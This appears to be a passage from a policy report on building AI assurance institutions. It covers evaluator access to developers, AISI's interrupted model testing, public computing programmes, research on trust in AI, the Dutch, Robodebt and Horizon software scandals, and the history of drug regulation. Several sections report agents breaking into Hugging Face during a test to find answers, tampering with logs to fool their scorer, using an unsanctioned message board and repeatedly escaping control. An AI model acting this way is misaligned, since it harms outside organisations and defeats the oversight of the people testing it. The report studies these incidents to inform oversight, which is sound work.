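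The public saw less of this evidence than of the evidence behind the October review. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

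Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" might be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If she is right, giving one trusted evaluator private access will produce better verdicts than public documents do, but it won't produce methods that other assessors can learn from. Early access helps a field mature only if assessors can share some of what they see with their colleagues. A public inspectorate could share confidential material among several cleared teams, whereas a company has little reason to arrange this with its rivals' evaluators.

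### Why access is hard to arrange after a failure

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and looked mostly at agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, according to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

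Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, noted that OpenAI had chosen that week as the period to investigate. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and some had tried to trick the software that scored them, including by tampering with logs. The investigators still learned a good deal, and METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But three people could not examine every period that might have mattered in six days. Where an AI system can alter its own records, investigators also need a separate copy that the system can't reach, and someone has to set that up before the incident.

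Ordinary products have a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose the maker of the triage tool deletes its logs after thirty days, and a hospital notices a run of missed strokes after six months. No court order can recover the deleted records. An inspector could run the current version of the tool on similar patients, but the developer may have updated it three times since. The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would barely cover this case. Keeping the tool's version number, inputs and advice for several years would be better, and it costs little beyond storage and protecting patients' privacy.

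The terms of access also get harder to agree on after a serious failure, because the company expects lawsuits and its lawyers will treat each document it hands over as possible evidence against it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR developed under calmer conditions. For METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, the company shared drafts and internal documents, gave written answers and made staff available for interviews. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) the following March, METR could read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic announced employee-like access seven months later.

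The new terms are better than the old ones. According to Сизов, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also cooperated without a crisis, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Such terms would be much harder to agree on in the week after a patient had died.

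Secure handling takes preparation too, because an assessor with access to confidential material becomes a target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both attacks near misses and increased its spending on security. A health ministry's testing body would hold patient records as well as developers' secrets, so it would need separate machines, vetted staff and rules about what may leave the building. Developers would be right to refuse access until these safeguards were in place.

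### AISI and the seventeen days

In 2026, AISI had money, skilled staff and years of practice, but no legal right to inspect. Its history shows that a government can build capacity quickly, but that others can easily interrupt the use of that capacity.

The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In November, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models, and later gave AISI access to models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

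*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The £120 million of October 2026 added to its existing funding, so a lack of money was not the problem.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners got the models.

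Anthropic had kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI before the news broke, Stan reports, and said that only a set of US organisations could use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched new models on 22 September, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

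The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at seventeen days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was probably longer for Mythos 5.1.

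During those seventeen days, AISI lost the chance to test new models before release, which is the work that most needs special access. It kept all its staff, software and funding, and could still use the same interface as other customers to study models that were on sale. A short interruption like this can be serious when developers release models every few weeks, because a model released untested may be out of date by the time access returns.

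A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. Because the White House had made a request rather than issued an order, a legal duty to test would have given the companies a good reason to decline the request. But the US government could have responded with a binding order. Earlier in 2026, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. Faced with conflicting demands from the two governments, a developer might have released its models later in Britain.

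A power to inspect is still worth having. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, down to its source code if necessary, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. This power is mainly useful for checking models already on the European market, so a similar British power would not replace AISI's early access. Britain could combine a modest power of this kind with an agreement with Washington on which country tests new models first. The health ministry is in a stronger position than AISI because its hospitals are the customers. It can refuse to buy a triage tool whose maker won't allow inspection, and no foreign government is likely to object.

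### A legal right that took two years to work

Legal powers don't guarantee working access either. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives approved researchers a right to internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can request it to study serious risks to society, such as how a recommendation system affects teenagers. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023.

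Researchers could not use this part of the law at first because the European Commission still had to write the rules on how to apply. It adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October 2025, twenty-six months after the platforms' duties began. A researcher now applies to a national regulator, which checks the applicant's independence, funding and data security before sending the platform a formal request. The platform has fifteen days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

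Another part of Article 40 covers data that is already public on a platform. Researchers did not have to wait for the procedure to seek this data, but platforms still resisted. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Some of the delay was justified, because internal platform data can reveal private messages or people's political views, and a badly designed procedure could have given the wrong people access. But the Commission could have drafted the rules while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, or at least tested the process with a few universities. A health ministry that asks parliament for inspection powers can avoid a similar delay by preparing the application form, security requirements and reply deadlines before the law takes effect. It also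 needs staff to process requests.

### Public programmes for computing power

Access to computing power is a different problem because most of the cost is equipment. To train models or study them closely, researchers need many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations.

The United States has planned a large programme but has so far run only a pilot. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource. Computing and data resources would take $2.25 billion of this, in instalments of $750 million every two years. The organisation running the programme would cost only $55–65 million a year. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, relying heavily on the donated resources described earlier, and by late 2025 it had supported several hundred research projects. The Foundation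 was then looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre, but Congress had not funded the task force's programme.

Britain bought its own supercomputers through its AI Research Resource, whose first phase cost about £300 million. Of that, £225 million went on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 GPUs. The government announced it in September 2023, and it was fully open by July 2025. University researchers and small firms can apply for time on it, and the government promised AISI priority access. A second machine, Dawn, is in Cambridge. In 2025 the government said it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

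British policy has been less steady than that plan suggests. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there. The delay will have had some benefit if it means that Edinburgh gets newer chips, but the researchers who had planned to use the first machine still had to find computing power elsewhere.

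The EU's main programme is EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and national governments that buys and runs supercomputers. It has selected nineteen "AI factories", which combine computing power with training and technical advice, and small firms can apply to use them for free for research and innovation. The Commission put total European and national investment in the supercomputers and AI factories at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. One of the machines, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 and cost around €500 million. EuroHPC offers allocations of different sizes, so a start-up testing an idea does not have to compete with a team training a large model.

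### Hardware loses value, but the people who allocate it need not

Suppose a science ministry buys a cluster of GPUs for £10 million, and its resale value falls by 30% a year as better chips appear. The cluster is worth £7 million after one year and £4.9 million after two. If power and maintenance cost £1 million a year, owning it for two years costs £7.1 million (£5.1 million in lost value and £2 million in running costs), even if nobody uses it.

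Suppose renting the same capacity would cost £4.5 million a year at full use, and the ministry pays only for the hours it needs. If researchers need a fifth of the capacity in the first two years, renting costs £1.8 million. Renting at full use would cost £9 million over those two years, so owning, at £7.1 million, is cheaper only if researchers use more than about 79% of the capacity.

The answer changes if the ministry keeps the cluster for longer. Over five years the cluster loses about £8.3 million in value and costs £5 million to run, a total of £13.3 million. Renting at full use would cost £22.5 million, so owning is cheaper if average use is above 59%. This assumes rental prices stay the same. If they fall as the chips age, average use must be higher to justify buying.

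| | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | £5.1m | £8.3m |
| Running costs | £2.0m | £5.0m |
| Total cost of owning | £7.1m | £13.3m |
| Cost of renting at full use | £9.0m | £22.5m |
| Use above which owning is cheaper | 79% | 59% |

The pattern matters more than the invented prices. A ministry should rent while it is unsure how many people will use the machine, and consider buying once there is a waiting list. Waiting also helps with hardware, because £10 million will probably buy a faster cluster in two years than it does now. There is no similar reason to expect that waiting would get the ministry a more experienced team for the same money.

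Relying on rented computers has drawbacks. Prices can rise in a shortage, and a cloud company may serve its largest customers first. Some assessors will be uneasy about testing an AI developer's model on machines that the developer or its business partner owns. These are reasons for a public body to own a small secure cluster for sensitive work, rather than buy a national supercomputer early. Buildings and grid connections can take years to arrange and can outlast several generations of chips, so a government that expects to need a large machine may want to prepare the site first and order the chips as late as it can.

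The rules and staff behind a computing programme last longer still. The staff have to decide who may apply, how to compare a medical project with one on climate, and how to stop companies from passing off commercial work as research. A team of six might cost £500,000 a year, so hiring them two years early would cost £1 million, less than a fifth of what the idle cluster loses in value in that time. They can practise on rented or donated computers, learn which applicants finish their projects, and keep using the same rules when the chips change. The American task force's budget has the same proportions, with tens of millions of dollars a year for the organisation and hundreds of millions for resources that need regular renewal.

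The rules for allocating computing power should provide for assessors from the start. Most programmes judge applications on scientific merit, and a careful rerun of a developer's tests may seem less original than a proposal for a new model. A programme could reserve, say, 5% of its capacity for independent testing and let other researchers use it when assessors don't need it. Checking a triage tool on past cases takes little computing power, so the health ministry could probably rent the machines it needs for years, as long as it has a right to examine the tool.

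## What is lost when trust in AI systems fails

A testing body with a right to examine the triage tool can find out how often it misses an emergency, but that doesn't settle whether nurses and patients trust the tool. Much of the case for building such institutions early depends on what happens when that trust breaks down and how hard it is to restore.

### Trust, warranted trust and use

People trust a system when they rely on it without checking every result. A nurse trusts a triage tool if she sends a patient to the waiting room on its advice. Her trust is warranted if it matches the tool's actual reliability. She may also use the tool without trusting it, for example if the hospital makes her enter every patient's symptoms and she ignores its advice.

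Suppose that 200 of a hospital's patients in a given month are emergencies, and that nurses working alone recognise 180 of them. Nurses who follow a tool that detects 190 would catch ten more, while nurses who follow one that detects only 160 would miss twenty more. A campaign that persuaded hospitals to trust both tools would do more harm than good.

Assurance should therefore aim at warranted trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people need to place trust well rather than simply have more of it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They point out that a car buyer relies on safety standards and tests rather than on the dealer's word, and that AI has few equivalents. They are campaigning for independent certification, but one can accept the distinction between warranted trust and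 more trust without accepting that remedy. If the aim is warranted trust, an assurance body can also do its job by lowering trust, for example by finding a dangerous fault in a popular tool and publishing it.

### Why a late start might be expensive

A trust failure is a loss of public or institutional confidence in AI systems after a visible harm, reaching beyond the system that caused it. People who think governments should build assurance institutions before one happens rely on these claims:

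- A failure in one system lowers confidence in others, including good ones.
- The lost confidence returns slowly or not at all.
- An institution already in place would have prevented the failure or cut it short.
- Building the institution afterwards costs more than building it beforehand.

The argument holds only if most of this is true. If patients went back to trusting good triage tools within a month of a scandal, the ministry would lose little by waiting. And if the testing body would have missed the fault anyway, opening it earlier would not have helped.

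The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) makes a version of this argument. The institute wants governments to adopt AI with confidence, and fears that they will respond to public anxiety with blunt restrictions, as many did after nuclear accidents. It recommends building assurance to avoid this. On 15 July 2026, it observed that AI had not yet had an event comparable to those accidents. Six days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into another company.

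### How far one failure spreads

The most direct evidence on how distrust spreads between AI systems comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung. In thirteen experiments with 3,724 participants, people read about a mistake made by either an AI system or an official in a government service, such as allocating disability benefits. They then judged how likely a different system or official was to make a mistake. Participants generalised more from the AI's failure than from the human's. *Algorithmic Transference* attributes this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

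Participants made these judgements minutes after reading a short text, so the results can't show how a patient would behave a year after a real scandal. But there is good reason to expect some distrust to spread between AI systems outside the laboratory too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount the claims of all sellers. A hospital manager who hears that one triage tool missed a run of strokes, and who has no independent information about the others, would be sensible to become more wary of them all.

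An assurance body that has already tested the five triage tools on sale in the country can therefore tell hospitals, on the day of a failure, which of them share the fault. Without those tests, hospitals have to guess, and the makers of the good tools will find it hard to prove in time that their tools don't have the fault.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Late in 2017, the American motoring association AAA had found that 63% of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In its next survey, after the crash that spring, 73% said they would be. The question was about self-driving cars in general, so the crash seems to have reduced trust in other companies' cars too.

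### How long the loss lasts

The belief that trust is easier to destroy than to create owes a lot to the psychologist Paul Slovic. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their home. They rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in its managers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news affected their trust much more than good news did. Slovic suggested that bad events are easier to notice, because an accident happens on a particular day while safe operation is a long absence of accidents. He also thought that distrust sustains itself, since people who distrust a plant avoid the contact that might change their minds.

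Only one of the good events had a substantial effect. In that event, local citizens and environmentalists formed a board to monitor the plant, and the board had legal authority to shut it down.

The study compared events of unequal weight. A cover-up is more dramatic than a year without problems, and it probably tells people more about the managers. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the exercise with genetically modified food in a survey of 396 people in Britain, published in 2004. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people who disliked the technology tended to give it more weight than those who supported the technology. If AI is similar, a scandal would damage trust more in a wary country than in an enthusiastic one.

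Experiments on algorithmic errors are consistent with Slovic's findings and have similar limits. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make predictions, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. That choice was costly because the human forecasts of student performance contained 15–29% more error. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers slightly. Seeing a system make mistakes can therefore lead people to reject it even when it is better than the alternative, but a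 hospital might reduce this reluctance by letting nurses overrule the tool.

None of these experiments lasted for years, but AAA's surveys did, and they show fear both rising and falling. The share of respondents who were afraid was 78% in early 2017, before the fall to 63%. It was still 71% a year after the Uber crash, but AAA reported 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023. The crash may account for the rise in 2018, but fear changed so much at other times that it is difficult to say how much of the later fear the crash caused. The evidence that a loss of trust spreads is therefore better than the evidence that it is permanent.

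### Use has grown while trust stayed low

People have widely adopted AI despite low trust in it. The broadest recent survey of trust in AI and its use is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly.

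The researchers had also surveyed 17 of these countries in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In those countries, the share of people who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who felt worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%.

Trust in AI varies widely between countries. The Tony Blair Institute gives figures of 79% for Nigeria, 76% for India and 68% for China, and describes trust as low in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. In its own polling, 45% of British adults saw AI as a risk to their society and 16% saw it as an opportunity. Results also depend on how the question is worded. A poll by the public relations firm Edelman in late 2025 put trust in AI in China at 87%, nineteen points above the Melbourne figure of 68%. In a 2025 Pew survey cited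 by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts questioned had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly.

People may use AI systems they distrust because an employer requires it or because a mistake would be harmless. Someone who wouldn't let a chatbot choose their cancer treatment may still ask it to shorten an email. In many public services, people have no choice. A benefits claimant, for example, can't choose which software the benefits office uses.

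These figures weaken the claim that AI will not spread without trusted institutions, at least for everyday uses. But people can say they distrust AI and still rely on it too much. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. If a ministry counts on low trust to hold back adoption, its hospitals may adopt an AI triage tool anyway, with nobody checking the results.

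### Three software scandals

Whether an institution already in place would have helped depends on the case. Governments in the Netherlands, Australia and Britain have each had a scandal in which officials trusted software, or a rule it applied, over the people who complained, though only the Dutch system used machine learning.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt, Australia | Post Office Horizon, UK |
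|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Risk model that learned from past cases | Fixed formula for averaging income | Accounting system |
| People harmed | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | More than 900 convicted; thousands more lost money |
| Money | At least €30,000 per recognised parent; over €5bn in all | A$751m wrongly collected; A$587m in settlements besides refunds | Over £1bn in compensation by mid-2025 |
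| From first use to official defeat | 2013 to 2019 | 2015 to 2019 | 1999 to 2019 |

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If officials found even a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, they could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials had also been pursuing some families in group fraud investigations that did not depend on the model.

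An outside audit could have found the model's nationality input quickly, but it wouldn't have changed the rule that turned small errors into ruinous debts, which caused most of the harm. People whose job was to check that rule noticed the problem. In 2017 one of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for more than 200 families. The authority did not act on either recommendation. The country's highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

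Robodebt used arithmetic simple enough to do on paper. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing, so the agency concluded they had claimed too much.

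A technical test would have shown the software working as its designers intended. But the law did not allow the agency to establish a debt this way, and government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against debts based on averaging, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the agency kept using the method for everyone else. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the legal advice when the office investigated in 2017. The scheme ended only when a claimant took the government to the Federal Court in 2019.

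Independent technical assessors would have helped most in the Horizon case. The software, made by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in the accounts of local post offices. The Post Office made subpostmasters, who ran the branches, repay the money, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. In 1999, as the Post Office was installing Horizon, Parliament repealed a rule that prosecutors must show a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. Courts in England and Wales then presumed that computers were working properly, and a subpostmaster without access to Fujitsu's records had little chance of proving otherwise.

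The Post Office eventually hired an outside investigator, Second Sight, in 2012. The firm's interim report described software defects in 2013, and the Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015. Subpostmasters had to sue to get a High Court judgment, in December 2019, that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Post Office kept using Horizon for years afterwards because its branches could not open without such a system.

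All three countries had courts, lawyers and auditors before the harm began, and the Netherlands and Australia also had ombudsmen whose job was to investigate complaints like these. Some of these checks found the fault years before the government admitted it, but there was no way to make the responsible organisation stop. A testing body whose reports a hospital can ignore might therefore detect a dangerous triage tool without protecting many patients. An institution set up earlier would plausibly have shortened the harm if it could see internal records, publish without permission and suspend a system. This is much less plausible for an institution that could only advise.

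The Dutch case also bears on whether building institutions later costs more. In January 2023 the Netherlands opened a unit in its data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with a first-year budget of €1 million that was to rise to €3.6 million by 2026. I see little evidence that the unit itself cost more because it started late. The harm that had built up in the meantime cost far more, at over €5 billion. That sum can't be treated as the cost of waiting, though, because a unit that examines algorithms might have left the repayment rule untouched.

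### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of a late response involving an advanced AI system. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the state's later complaint, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and that five customer datasets were accessed. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

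The US federal government had only voluntary arrangements for such systems. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Such an assessment might not have helped, because the agents escaped during a test inside the company.

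Within two days, there was a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, two representatives proposed security standards for AI agents, and on 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when agents hack others (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In early August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but weeks later it had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

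The European Union had passed its AI Act two years earlier, and its powers over the most capable models happened to begin on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could now carry out inspections, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

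The AI Office soon used these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, had both given it documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that the office had sent such requests, but did not name the companies.

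The European law has gaps as well. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The law also doesn't make clear how severe a "serious incident" must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required this report but might not require one for future incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

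California's own Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act had required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it did not give the state a power like the AI Office's to inspect models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena on 30 September, ten weeks after the announcement, and sued on 16 November under general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while disclosing only 27 incidents publicly. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press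 that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address that problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

If the figures in the complaint are right, regulators could have learned about the danger from dozens of smaller incidents, some of them perhaps before July. LawAI, a legal research institute, drew this conclusion in August. Its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate to be "in place before the next major incident".

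It is less clear that this was a full failure of trust. Institutions did lose confidence. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states pressing the company for answers. Suspicion also extended to Anthropic, which faced the Commission's questions too, though it had its own incident to explain. But lawsuits and bills are weak evidence of whether ordinary people stopped trusting or using AI.

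A public institution does not guarantee safe testing either. LawAI noted that by late August, Meta and Britain's AISI had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents. A government laboratory that tests dangerous systems takes on some of the danger, and an accident there could damage confidence in the institution that is supposed to assure people that AI systems are safe.

### Trust without protection

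Early institutions could also do harm by leading people to trust AI systems they shouldn't. In the Melbourne survey, 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place. That is encouraging if the mechanisms work, but if they don't, a certificate on a bad triage tool would lead nurses to follow the tool when they would otherwise have been careful.

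In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in North Carolina, which acted early on its own use of AI. They interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI, five before it released its plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also read 49 policy documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and recorded whether each rule was in force and who could invoke it.

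The rules already in force mostly helped the state keep track of its own use of AI. Agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and set up oversight teams. They also had to notify people whom AI might affect, but the policy requiring this notice expressly creates no enforceable right. A person refused a benefit could use the ordinary appeals process, but someone who doesn't know that AI played a part has little reason to question its role. The researchers also found no rule in force that let a person challenge an AI system's part in a decision or have its error corrected.

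The reason for this sequence was largely practical. The governor could require inventories by executive order, and existing offices could compile them. An enforceable right needed legislation, and two bills with enforcement provisions had not moved since 2025, though neither was aimed at the state's own systems. Several council members also saw trust as the starting point. "We started with trust, making sure every North Carolinian felt protected," one said.

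Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection". If inventories and a published plan persuade people that the government has AI under control, legislators may feel less pressure to give anyone a means of redress. The researchers say they have not shown this happening, and they do not accuse officials of intending it. They interviewed no residents, so they cannot say whether the plan raised public trust. Their evidence does show that visible oversight can arrive well before protection. Visible oversight may also last longer, since in April 2025 the US government dropped its requirements to notify people about AI and let them opt out, but kept the inventories.

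Two dates in the state's plan will help test the idea. The plan recommends creating a way for the public to give feedback on AI by December 2026 and disclosing AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. If the feedback goes to an office that can correct errors, and claimants learn from the disclosure how to appeal, the inventories will have been a first step. If officials instead cite the inventories as a reason to wait, the researchers' worry will look justified.

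A health ministry can reduce this risk when it sets up its testing body. It could give patients the right, from the first day, to know that a tool helped assess them and to ask a nurse to look again. It could also give the body authority to suspend a tool during an investigation, much like the authority of the citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students. Until the body has reliable methods, it should describe its work modestly to the public, because patients who hear that an official body "oversees" triage tools will probably assume that it has tested them.

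## Institutions built before and after failure in other industries

Many regulators in other industries began after a disaster, so their history gives the health ministry some idea of what to expect if it waits for one. In the United States, the present system of drug approval, the nuclear industry's safety institute and the regulator of company auditors all began this way. Parliament created Britain's fertility regulator without a disaster to prompt it. An American law on home recording and the EU's rules on medical devices imposed duties that did not fit the technology or the assessors available.

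### Drug approval after the elixir deaths

By 1937 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspectors and chemists across the country but no power to check a drug before it went on sale. Reformers had introduced a bill in 1933 to change this, but it was still deadlocked four years later, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*.

That September a Tennessee company, Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had safely prescribed as a tablet for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and that the law did not require it to do more. More than a hundred people died, many of them children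 with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* puts the number at 105, and USP puts it at 107.

The FDA put almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the recall. They tracked down 200 salesmen, went through thousands of order slips and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons had caused all the deaths. The legal basis for the recall was narrow. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA could seize it as misbranded. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no authority to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution".

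President Roosevelt signed a law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths, that required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law also formally authorised factory inspections and let the agency seek injunctions, as FDA's *Part II* explains. The rules on new drugs took effect at once. This was possible because Congress already had a bill it had debated for five years, the FDA had field staff, and scientists knew how to test for poisons. A few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, and published studies had already linked diethylene glycol to kidney damage. The agency had lacked only the power to demand such tests, and the deaths led Congress to grant it.

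Ballentine credits the 1938 law with sparing the United States the thalidomide disaster 25 years later. She worked for the FDA, but her claim is largely right. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, while the United States had fewer than twenty known cases. The escape was narrow, though, because under the 1938 law an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. An examiner named Frances Kelsey held this one up by repeatedly objecting that it was incomplete. Meanwhile, the manufacturer had legally given trial supplies to more than 1,000 doctors. Congress tightened both rules in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and began to require proof that a drug was effective as well as safe.

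Most of the evidence that American drug law became too strict concerns these later rules. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 changes to 16 a year afterwards, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists later compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though not by as much, so regulation probably explains only part of the American decline.

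### A safety institute for nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Nobody died in the accident, but the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

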